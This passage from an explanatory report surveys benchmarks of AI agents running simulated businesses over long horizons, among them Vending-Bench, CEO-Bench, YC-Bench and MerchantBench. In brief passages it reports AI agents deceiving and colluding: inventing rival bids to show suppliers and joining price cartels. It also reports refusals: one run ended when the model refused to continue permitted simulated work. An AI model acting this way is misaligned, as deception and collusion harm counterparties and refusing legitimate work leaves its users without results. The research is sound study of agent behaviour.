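Practice raised GPT-5's scores on the November scale from 13.89% to 15.47% on easy and from 7.16% to 10.21% on medium. GPT-5 also researched more. It unlocked blue Ferris wheels in half of its games, and in one run it built a green roller coaster and a green Ferris wheel, a tier no other agent reached. So part of what looked like short-sightedness may have been unfamiliarity with the game. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5 had learned to aim for research or had only learned to open better, which would let it afford research earlier.

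The other models mostly gained nothing or got worse. Grok 4 doubled its medium score, from 0.62% to 1.24%, but fell from 6.62% to 2.66% on easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 4.53% to 0.83% on easy and from 1.43% to 0.88% on medium. Part of Sonnet's decline had little to do with what it learned, because in six of nine runs with the longer instructions it repeatedly failed to format its output correctly and eventually waited until the game ended.

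The notes were poor. Many repeated the manual or recorded details of a single day, and agents tended to attribute whatever happened next to their latest action. Sonnet credited one food shop with raising the park's rating from 11 to 46, although the rise was due more to the park becoming clean again.

Grok 4 bought a roller coaster one day and sold it the next, and its daily result went from a loss of $18,880 to a profit of $6,966. It concluded in its notes that removing a duplicate ride can increase profit. But the loss was mostly the purchase price and the profit was mostly the proceeds of the sale, so the two results are almost no evidence of what the ride would have earned if Grok had kept it. An agent that judges purchases this way will learn from practice that investing is a mistake.

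Without the manual, GPT-5 improved with practice from 3.69% to 7.78% on easy mode but fell from 5.57% to 1.36% on medium. In the medium games, it often built a Ferris wheel before there were enough guests to fill it, and it kept building attractions and then demolishing them for underperforming. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found no clear reason for the decline.

### Looking four days ahead

If agents do badly because they can't foresee the results of their actions, giving them foresight should help. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 Nano and a simulator that behaves exactly as the game does. Each morning, the model played out five possible continuations in the simulator, each four days long. The harness picked the continuation that turned out best and carried out its first action in the real game. The model was the same throughout and received no training.

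In the revised figures, lookahead raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 0.29% to 0.96% on easy and from 0.44% to 1.60% on medium. The gain was largest on the islands layout in medium mode, where its average park value rose from $4,400 to $93,300, ahead of GPT-5's $79,200 without lookahead. Park values roughly doubled on the other two medium layouts. With lookahead, a medium game took more than six hours and cost about $8, compared with 42 minutes and 27 cents without it.

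Looking ahead helped only when the predictions were accurate. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tried WALL-E, a system in which a language model predicts what will happen next using rules learned from earlier play. With those predictions, GPT-5 Nano's easy score fell from 0.36% to 0.07% on the November scale. WALL-E apparently couldn't predict well what a crowd of partly random guests would do, so choosing based on its predictions was worse than not looking ahead.

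The lookahead result is the paper's most direct evidence that foresight improves play, because lookahead changes what the agent can foresee without changing the game. It is weaker evidence about long-term investment. Lookahead multiplied the score by 3.3 on easy and 3.6 on medium, so it helped almost as much on easy, where there was nothing to research. Four days is long enough to see a carousel pay off, but seldom long enough to see the benefit of unlocking a ride, saving for it and building it. If the harness ranked continuations by park value, it would have discouraged slow research, which lowers that value by $500 a day until the player uses the result.

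Some of the improvement came from better knowledge and fewer mistakes rather than from foresight. The simulator applied the game's exact rules, including how quickly crowds make a park dirty, and it let the agent discard invalid actions before wasting a day on them. A version with a much longer lookahead could show how much the research decisions matter, but it would need even more computation.

Skyfall has a commercial interest in this result. Its founders are developing "world models", systems that predict the consequences of actions, to run companies, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that Skyfall plans to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and let its AI run much of it. This commercial interest is a reason for others to repeat the experiment, using the published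 code.

### Where the test stands

All the scores above come from models released in 2025. The July 2026 revision adds Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text, and two agents trained by reinforcement learning, but none of the leading models of 2026. Current models may do much better in this game than GPT-5 and its contemporaries did. A hard mode, still in development, will last 250 days and add debt, the ability to reshape the land, and guests with individual preferences.

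The nearest later evidence comes from a different game, the strategy card game Earthborne Rangers, which Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play 30 times each in 2026. The models stayed well below expert humans and did not get better at basic tactics with repetition. Before each game, the player builds a deck of 24 cards that affects the rest of the game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The models did not explore these options enough, but Epoch AI identifies poor tactics as the main limit on their scores, so much of their difficulty was in handling the current round. Characters played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tired so quickly that they lasted only about 7.7 rounds per in-game day, compared with 5.3 for random play.

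## The view that longer episodes mainly test reliable execution

A medium game of Mini Amusement Parks lasts twice as long as an easy one, so an agent that sometimes wastes a morning on an invalid command will waste about twice as many, even if it plans equally well in both. Sinha and colleagues think, more generally, that language models usually fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in carrying out the plan, and that researchers have often blamed reasoning or planning instead. Their main example is an experiment by Shojaee and colleagues in which models followed the right procedure for many steps before going wrong. Sinha and colleagues argue that a model that starts correctly must have the right plan, so its later failure is one of execution.

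### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors at each step are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing about 693. When the error rate is small, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

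This is the "illusion" in the paper's title. Improving step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task the agent can reliably complete ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues show that the length of tasks models can complete could keep doubling, as it does on METR's chart, even as gains in step accuracy shrink towards zero.

Sinha and colleagues state two assumptions behind the formula. One is that the agent never corrects itself, so any error makes the whole task fail. That is nearly true of a running total, which stays wrong after one slip unless a later slip happens to cancel it. It is rarely true of a management game. An agent that wastes 1% of its days loses, on average, half a day in a 50-day game and one day in a 100-day game, so its normalised score should hardly change with length, except that lost income delays later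 purchases. The formula can explain a steep fall in scores as such a game gets longer only if the agent makes some mistakes that it can't, or doesn't, recover from.

The other assumption is that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in half its runs, and gets 2% of steps wrong in those runs and none wrong in the others. Its average accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 693 steps about once in a thousand attempts. It will actually do so about half the time.

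METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real agents are often more like this. If a model has an even chance at a task and its errors are independent, six attempts will all end the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's six attempts all ended the same way on about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon. This is partly because the tasks differ in difficulty, but that supports the same conclusion. Something about the particular task, such as a missing piece of knowledge, seems to have decided most outcomes.

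### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues' running-total test deliberately removes planning. A dictionary of words and numbers gives the model all the knowledge it needs, and the word it receives each turn is the plan. In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to reply with the new total without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95% per turn at most, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn.

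Sinha and colleagues checked each new total against the model's own previous one, so an earlier mistake did not count again. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

Two likely reasons for the decline were that the growing text was harder to handle and that the model was affected by seeing its own earlier mistakes. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to the record.

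Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake. Self-conditioning violates the formula's second assumption and makes performance worse than the formula predicts, because one error makes the next more likely.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when the record was entirely wrong as when it was correct. Deleting old turns from the record also helped models that don't reason. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully remove the effect.

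Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In a separate test, the researchers measured the largest batch of words each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 432, Grok 4 at 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 120. These figures are not comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because a model working within a single turn never has to continue from its earlier answers and can add up subtotals in any order.

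These models all date from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 would very probably do much better, and an agent with a programming tool could avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code. Sinha and colleagues accept that tools can do some of the work, though an agent still has to call the right tool each time, and many steps in real work are too vague to turn into a program.

The experiment shows that a score can fall with length even when there is nothing to plan. It can't show how much of the fall has the same cause in a business game such as running a theme park, where the agent has to choose its own actions. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including WebShop, where agents shop online. But they describe success on the running total as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where several plans may be correct and the choice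 of plan affects how many steps follow and how hard they are.

### A vending machine that has to stay open

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench on a similar idea but in a business setting. Each part of the job is easy, so an agent that fails over a long run probably lacks what they call long-term coherence, the ability to keep doing easy things.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 product slots. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and waits a few days for delivery. A second AI agent, standing in for a human worker, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Simulated customers buy less when prices are high and more on some days of the week. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent usually recovers the cost of stock soon after it arrives, so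 it needs much less foresight than it would to research staff for a future theme park.

In the original version, a run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The number of simulated days therefore depended on how much the agent did each day. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. The table shows some of their results from February 2025, with net worth in dollars. The last column shows how far into the run the agent made its last sale, on average.

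| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 82% of the run |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 80% |
| Human (one person, one run) | 844 | 844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 50% |

The human had no experience of the game and played for five hours, so $844 is a rough guide at best. The difference between the average and the worst run is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average but sold nothing in its worst run.

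That run lasted about 18 simulated days. Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It only needed to wait and try again, but it concluded that the business was about to collapse, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

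Sonnet could have recovered from the original error under the rules. It still had most of its money, and the goods were on their way. The run ended because of how Sonnet responded to the error, so in a test like this, how often an agent fails to recover matters more than how often it makes errors. The episode looks a lot like self-conditioning, with each alarmed message making another more likely, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this by altering the record.

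Other runs ended in inactivity. o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day while the fee used up its cash. Across the four main models, activity dropped noticeably after about 120 days.

The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history and had to keep anything older in notes, so forgetting is an obvious possible cause of the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model broke down and when its history outgrew this limit, which they take as a sign that memory was not the cause. Their finding is evidence against a sudden failure at the limit, but an agent could still suffer later from a fact it had failed to write down or look up. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never read any of them.

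### What the test measures now

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI reports that the main score is an average over five runs, and that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 over the year. This is an estimate of what the game allows, whether or not a person has earned that much.

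Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives figures from early 2026 of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. In a mid-year talk, Petersson showed Claude Opus 4.7 in first place, followed by the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and then GPT-5.5. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because the article describes a year of competitive operation, which suggests the Arena version, where several agents run rival machines.

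A model that averages $8,000 over five one-year runs can't often be abandoning its business in the third week. But even $11,182 is less than a fifth of $63,000. If the best models now keep the machine running, most of the remaining gap must come from which suppliers they find, what they pay and what they charge.

Some newer models do worse, which is the strongest hint that what the test measures has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both scored below Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. A newer model is unlikely to have become worse at remembering to restock a machine. Petersson thinks Opus 4.8 scored lower because Anthropic had removed a part of its training meant to develop business skills, and he cites the company's documentation for the removal.

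Honesty may also affect scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models, and that the company found no examples of the deception it had seen in them. Opus 5, by contrast, set its record while inventing rival bids to show suppliers, according to TechRepublic. A made-up bid can get an agent a better price, so a model that refuses to lie gives up some income. Since Opus 4.8 differed from earlier models in both collusion and deception, its lower score can't show how much each change lowered it.

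In early 2025, a low score on Vending-Bench was decent evidence that an agent could not stay on task. For the leading models of 2026, it is much weaker evidence of that, even though the task is longer. Low scores on other tests of coherence are also ambiguous. In *MerchantBench* (2026), agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, and the best one finished with 27.3% of the average human's net assets. That figure alone could reflect an agent that lost track of the task a few months in, or one that stayed on task all year but bought the wrong products.

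### HORIZON and the causes of failure

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail by labeling what went wrong in the records of failed runs, on a large scale, using a benchmark called HORIZON. They agree with Sinha and colleagues that small errors compound. But they argue that planning errors and forgetting also become the dominant failures as tasks get longer, so more reliable steps alone won't fix the problem.

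HORIZON measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need, so clicking the same broken button 50 times does not make a task longer. It extends short tasks by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks into one. In one web example, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush, then look up the cost of a cancelled order, and then the cost of a pending one. METR would not count this task as longer by its definition, because the parts are unrelated. The task also contains no delayed investment. It mainly tests whether an agent can keep several errands in mind.

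The tests covered websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 runs between them, and 1,995 failed. As tasks got longer, success rates tended to hold up at first and then drop sharply. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, and 41%, 26% and 7% of the time on progressively longer ones.

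Independent errors would not produce such a steep fall. If the four levels stand for one, two, three and four subtasks, an agent that completes each subtask 93% of the time should still complete all four about 74% of the time. So something got worse as the tasks grew. Planning several subtasks together may be harder than planning each separately, as Wang and colleagues believe. Self-conditioning or interference, such as one block knocking over another, could also explain the fall. The labels matter because the curve alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

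A language model assigned the labels, choosing among seven types of failure: planning errors, forgetting an instruction that is still in view, running out of memory, letting early mistakes build up, false assumptions, misread instructions, and trouble with the environment. To check the categories, two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one human, also on 40 runs, was 0.84.

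These numbers are respectable, but 40 runs is 2% of the failures. The model also agreed more closely with one person than the two experts agreed with each other, so it may have learned one reasonable reading of the categories where another expert would use a different one.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a planning error. Wang and colleagues include both bad plans, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer is complete, and wrong actions despite a sound plan, such as a syntax error or a wrong command option. Sinha and colleagues would call the second kind a failure of execution. HORIZON's judge classified 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's as planning errors, but the published totals combine the two kinds, so we can't tell from them which side is right.

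The robot-arm results show how much the set-up can affect the labels. The judge labelled nearly 95% of failures there as planning errors, but the model's whole task was to write a complete list of movements in advance, which the simulator then carried out. The model could not see the result of one movement before choosing the next, so the judge had little else to attribute failures to.

The claim about length is also less well supported than it sounds. Wang and colleagues break down failures by model and task type, but not by task length. Planning errors were common overall, and success fell as tasks grew, but neither fact shows that planning errors made up a larger share of failures on longer tasks. Some of the figures also conflict. One chart attributes 27.5% of all failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together, while another gives 20.8% for GPT and 6.6% for Claude,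 and no average of those two can reach 27.5%. The second chart's caption also names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the success rates match those reported elsewhere for the newer models.

The differences between the two models are easier to believe because they are large. On operating-system tasks, memory limits accounted for about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's failures. Across all tasks, they accounted for only 2% of Claude's failures. Claude more often failed because it misread an instruction or didn't handle an unexpected response from the system. The models' overall success rates were fairly close, at 33% and 40%. A developer who saw only those rates might give both models better memory, which would probably help Claude very little.

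## The view that a long simulation should test the whole job

Wang and colleagues used labels to separate planning errors from other failures in long runs. Several designers of business simulations prefer not to separate them, because the jobs people may give agents never require planning alone. Chen and colleagues, at Princeton, make this argument for CEO-Bench. They think that once short tasks are no longer the bottleneck, agents will need to pursue a distant goal under uncertainty, extract information from noisy data, adapt as conditions change, and coordinate many decisions, all at the same time.

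The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* relays their example of Apple in 1997, when the company was 90 days from bankruptcy and Steve Jobs cut its range to four kinds of computer: a desktop and a portable each for consumers and professionals. To do that well, Jobs had to think ahead, but he also had to judge the market, drop existing plans and bring the whole company into line.

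The abilities are also hard to separate inside a simulation. Market research is a delayed investment because it costs money now and brings returns only later, but it buys information, which is worthless unless the agent changes its prices or products in response. Giving the agent that information for free would make the simulation a cleaner test of planning, but it would also make the agent's job easier than any manager's.

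### A software company for 500 days

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left after 500 days, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers. The programs can also search a company database of 19 tables.

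Each simulated customer belongs to one of 26 groups and has a highest acceptable price and a minimum quality, which rises with the price. The customer subscribes if the product meets both requirements. The agent can't see these requirements and has to infer them from sign-ups, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network.

Mistakes take time to show. Customers reconsider their subscriptions only on billing days, 30 days apart, so someone let down the day after paying may not leave for another four weeks. Satisfaction also changes gradually:

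$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)(Q_t - R_t)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the quality the customer experiences on day $t$, $R_t$ is the quality the customer expects at that price, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly opinions change. Satisfaction affects the company's reputation, which multiplies the number of new prospects, and reputation spreads between related groups. An agent that saves money by letting its servers overload can therefore lose sales weeks later among people who never used the overloaded service.

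The agent pays for research up front, and the size and timing of the resulting improvement are uncertain. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising customers' expectations, and they copy broad improvements more readily than ones aimed at a single group of customers.

Explicit formulas determine nearly all of this, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they see in Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. They also compare how money grows in the two tests. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5's average balance climbed fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700. In the model's best CEO-Bench run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and eventually reached $12.6 million.

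### Most models lost money

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, always with the same seed, and ranked each model by its best run. The table shows some results from the July 2026 version of the paper.

| Player | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,000 | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,314,000 | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,000 | 1 of 3 | 378 |
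| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Scripted baseline | $15,756,000 | not reported | 500 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Ranking models by their best run favors those with erratic results. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second because of one run, and it went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost at least 63% of its money in every run.

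The three profitable models also ran very different companies. Opus 4.8 signed up many customers early but had none left by the middle of the run. Sol grew even faster but had no customers left by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

The models' dollar figures in the table are uncertain, because they were much higher in the June version of the paper. In that version, as The Decoder reported, Fable 5's best run made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8's $27.8 million and GPT-5.5's $21.3 million, all above the script's $15.76 million. One Fable 5 run had stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Opus 4.8 had answered some of the requests. The July version doesn't explain the drop. The script's score stayed the same, so the simulated market probably changed little. The drop may be due to how the researchers ran the models, or to luck, since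 each model had only three attempts.

### Forecasting cash four weeks ahead

A final balance is indirect evidence of foresight, so Chen and colleagues also measured foresight directly. Every simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks later, and the researchers compared the forecast with the actual amount. They averaged the errors over the first four weeks, when most models were still in business. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20.

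In those weeks, though, the company has few customers, and most of the change in its cash comes from the agent's own spending. In Fable 5's best run, an opening-day forecast that cash would stay at $1 million would have been about 60% too high by day 30. An agent could have come close by subtracting its planned spending from its starting cash. The weak models' large errors suggest that they misjudged what their own plans would cost. The strong models' small errors are weaker evidence that they predicted the slow effects of research or reputation, because those effects mostly come later.

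The comparison also leaves out the mid-ranked models. All three weak models went bankrupt in every run, so they differ from Fable 5 in almost every way. Forecasts from Qwen 3.7 Max, which survived but lost money, would better show whether foresight separates the winning models from those that only survive.

Forecasts late in a run have the opposite problem. On day 469, when the company had $12.59 million, Fable 5 wrote a program that projected the company's cash to the end of the run under several assumptions about how many customers would renew. The central estimate was $12.60 million and the company finished with $12.63 million, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate.

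### The script that beat every model

The scripted baseline sells to one customer group at fixed prices. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $200 a day improving it for everyone. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising. Each week it can move server capacity up or down one step to match use, and its support budget grows with the number of customers. It does no market research and ignores social media.

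Chen and colleagues chose these settings with a grid search, which runs every combination of a few options and keeps the best. They tried two price lists, two choices of target group, three levels of spending and two cash floors, below which the script stops optional spending. They ran each of the 24 combinations for the full 500 days.

A script that never looks ahead got the highest score on CEO-Bench, but that doesn't show that the benchmark requires little planning. The script gives up short-term gains without weighing up whether to invest, because its designers had already decided that it would. By day 20 it has put about $120,000 into a product it has not yet advertised. Leaving out server costs, it could continue without any revenue until about day 130 before reaching its $100,000 cash floor.

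The search did much of the remaining planning. Like an agent with a perfect simulator, it ran 24 courses of action to the end and kept the one that earned the most. That took 12,000 simulated days, while each model gets one 500-day attempt. The search also used the same seed as the models' runs, so the winning settings may partly fit that seed's random events. The script also picks advertising channels from the simulator's own table of what works for each group, which the models have to discover for themselves. This makes it partly an oracle, a reference policy with information hidden from the tested agents.

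So the result is poor evidence that planning doesn't matter, but better evidence against another of the designers' claims, that success requires "continually revising strategy" as conditions shift. The script makes only routine adjustments, yet it beat every model in the July results. At the level agents have reached so far, choosing a good strategy at the start seems to matter more than adapting it. Fable 5 came close to the script's strategy in one respect, putting 88% of its development money into improvements for particular groups, compared with 97% for the script and 11% for Grok 4.20.

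Adaptation may matter more for higher scores. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with roughly $2.2 billion, but they assume that it wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups, then cut the total by about half. Nobody has shown a strategy that comes near this figure. Researchers would learn more by running the winning script on new seeds without the channel table, and by letting the models practise before the scored run.

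### YC-Bench and the value of keeping notes

YC-Bench was designed partly in response to Vending-Bench, which He and colleagues thought gave feedback too quickly. In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a wrong price sees sales drop the next day. The startup in YC-Bench has eight employees and six clients, and the agent's early choices of client affect how much work it can do months later.

The main delayed benefit is trust, which makes a client's later jobs quicker. But each completed job slightly lowers trust with all the other clients, so an agent that spreads its work across six clients gets little of this speedup. Payroll is the delayed cost, because everyone assigned to a completed job gets a permanent raise of about 1%. An agent that puts all eight employees on every job will have raised its payroll by at least half after 50 jobs.

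He and colleagues tested 12 models on three seeds each. Only three consistently finished above the $200,000 they started with: Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and seven finished below their starting cash. The leaders pulled ahead after about 60 days, once they had concentrated on one or two clients.

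How much a model used its notepad was the strongest predictor of success. The harness kept only the last 20 turns of history, so an agent that wrote nothing down would forget which clients had cheated it. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. The three best models recorded the dishonest clients and took jobs from them about a quarter as often as the next-best model. The notes contained no blacklist in two-thirds of all runs.

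Taking notes alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them more often than GLM-5 did, yet it averaged $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether the staff could meet a deadline and a rule to take one job at a time, but on turn 8 it accepted four jobs without checking any of them.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 jobs from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but still averaged $394,000, nearly four times as much as the agent that had good rules but didn't follow them.

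Sonnet's failure is probably the best argument for testing the whole job. Sonnet would have passed a separate planning test that required the deadline formula. An execution test would have supplied the plan and checked each step. Sonnet failed to connect planning with execution, which an agent has to do itself only when it does both.

### A year running an online shop

*MerchantBench*, built by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, gives the agent an online shop with 2,000 yuan in cash, a 1,000-yuan deposit and room for 50 listings. The agent chooses from 98,843 real products and can act twice per simulated day. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop pays the supplier immediately but receives the sale price only some time after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come later, and they lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for all its products.

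The researchers ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses: ReAct, which is minimal, and Hermes, which adds tools for code, planning and memory. The best combination was Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, with average final assets of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 217,610 yuan, which gives Qwen a normalised score of 27.3%. The standard deviation of Qwen's three runs was 55% of their mean, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol's 52,930 yuan could easily be chance.

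This benchmark also has a script, which checks the shop daily, removes products that have stopped selling or have supplier problems, and replaces them using the daily market report. The script made 24,480 yuan, outperforming six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. But the human players made almost nine times as much, so fixed rules fall much further short here than in CEO-Bench. A script tuned by search might have done better.

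The activity records show that some agents stopped paying attention, while others stayed active but ran the shop badly. The researchers measured the share of its chances to act that each agent used during its least active 30 days. The human players used 100%, while Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, the best combination, used only 22%. Sol in ReAct used 99.4% and made nearly as many tool calls as the human players, yet it finished with 40,890 yuan, less than a fifth of their average.

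Sol's business was too small. It handled 996 orders with a profit margin of 51%, while the human players averaged 9,442 orders at 35%. The human players also moved to more expensive products as their cash grew and changed what they sold with the seasons.

Some of the failures began with a false belief that an agent saved in its notes. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, although demand for each product did not depend on the others. Its listings fell from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322.

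On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max began treating day 285 as the end of the year and stopped filling empty slots, although 83 days remained. A good planner also stops investing near the end, so the decision was consistent with the mistaken date. An observer who saw only the empty slots could easily have called it short-sighted. The researchers summarize such runs by saying that "long-running does not necessarily mean long-horizon".

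### Finding out which ability failed

When everything is tested together, similar final balances can hide different failures, as in the bicycle-hire shop, so the designers record behaviour as well as money. Besides forecasts, Chen and colleagues measured how much of an agent's advertising budget for each customer group went to the channel that worked best for that group. Choosing at random would give 20%. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than that and the three weak models did worse, which is good evidence that the weak models weren't learning from their own sales data. To measure planning, Chen and colleagues counted how often the word "if" appeared in an agent's notes. The better models used it more, but the count could reflect writing style as much as planning. The July paper has no comparable measure of adaptation, although The Decoder reports that the June version had one, based on how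 quickly a model noticed a competitor's move.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online retail, reports six capability scores and total assets for 18 models. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about 14 times its starting money, but came 16th at avoiding fraud. No model was strong on all seven measures. A model can evidently run a profitable business despite a serious weakness, which a ranking by total assets alone would hide.

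*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at diagnosis. The agent runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad, and it has to deal with tariffs, permits and customer questions. Fifteen models each played ten times, starting with $80,000, and 51% of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488. A strategy that human experts wrote made $436,195 using only information the agents could also see. Unlike the CEO-Bench script, this strategy keeps revising its estimates of demand during the run.

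The detailed measures show different reasons for weak results. Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22% of its starting capital, while MiniMax M3 spent more but bought goods that sold slowly. Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customers' questions into sales, the highest rate of any model, but ranked in the middle overall.

Pan and colleagues ran controlled comparisons that help to explain Opus's position. They changed one behaviour at a time in scripted policies and compared the sensible version with careless ones. Choosing products based on evidence of demand added $63,600 over the better of two careless policies, and pricing to cover full costs added $50,300. Answering customers with proper evidence added only $5,600. The final balance therefore depends mostly on products and prices, and an agent can serve customers very well and gain little from it. None of the comparisons tested a policy that plans months ahead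 against one that plans only days ahead, so they don't measure how much of the balance depends on planning.

Pan and colleagues also trace each gain or loss back to the actions behind it. In one Gemini 3.5 Flash run, a product priced with the right delivery costs for Brazil earned a margin of 31.5%, while another lost 37% because the model had underestimated those costs. This method works well when a decision and the resulting gain or loss belong to the same sale. It may work badly when an action earns nothing itself but makes a later one possible, because the first would appear in the records as a loss and all the profit would appear under the second.

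Another feature of their simulator could handle such cases. It can save the market, the agent's files and its conversation on any day, and continue from that point with a different decision or model. A researcher could undo one early investment, leave everything before it unchanged, and see what the business would be worth at the end.

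## The view that payoff structure, not length, makes planning hard

Pan and colleagues changed one behaviour at a time inside a large simulation. Researchers in reinforcement learning often change the task instead, making it so small that an agent faces only one real difficulty, and then increasing that difficulty in stages. Their results support the view that how hard it is to plan depends mainly on how the payoffs are arranged, and much less on the number of steps.

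### Small tasks that change one thing

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of such tasks from DeepMind and compares them to unit tests, which check single parts of a program. An agent starts each task knowing nothing and learns by trial and error, usually over 1,000 or 10,000 episodes. Many of the tasks come in a range of sizes, so the results show the size at which learning fails.

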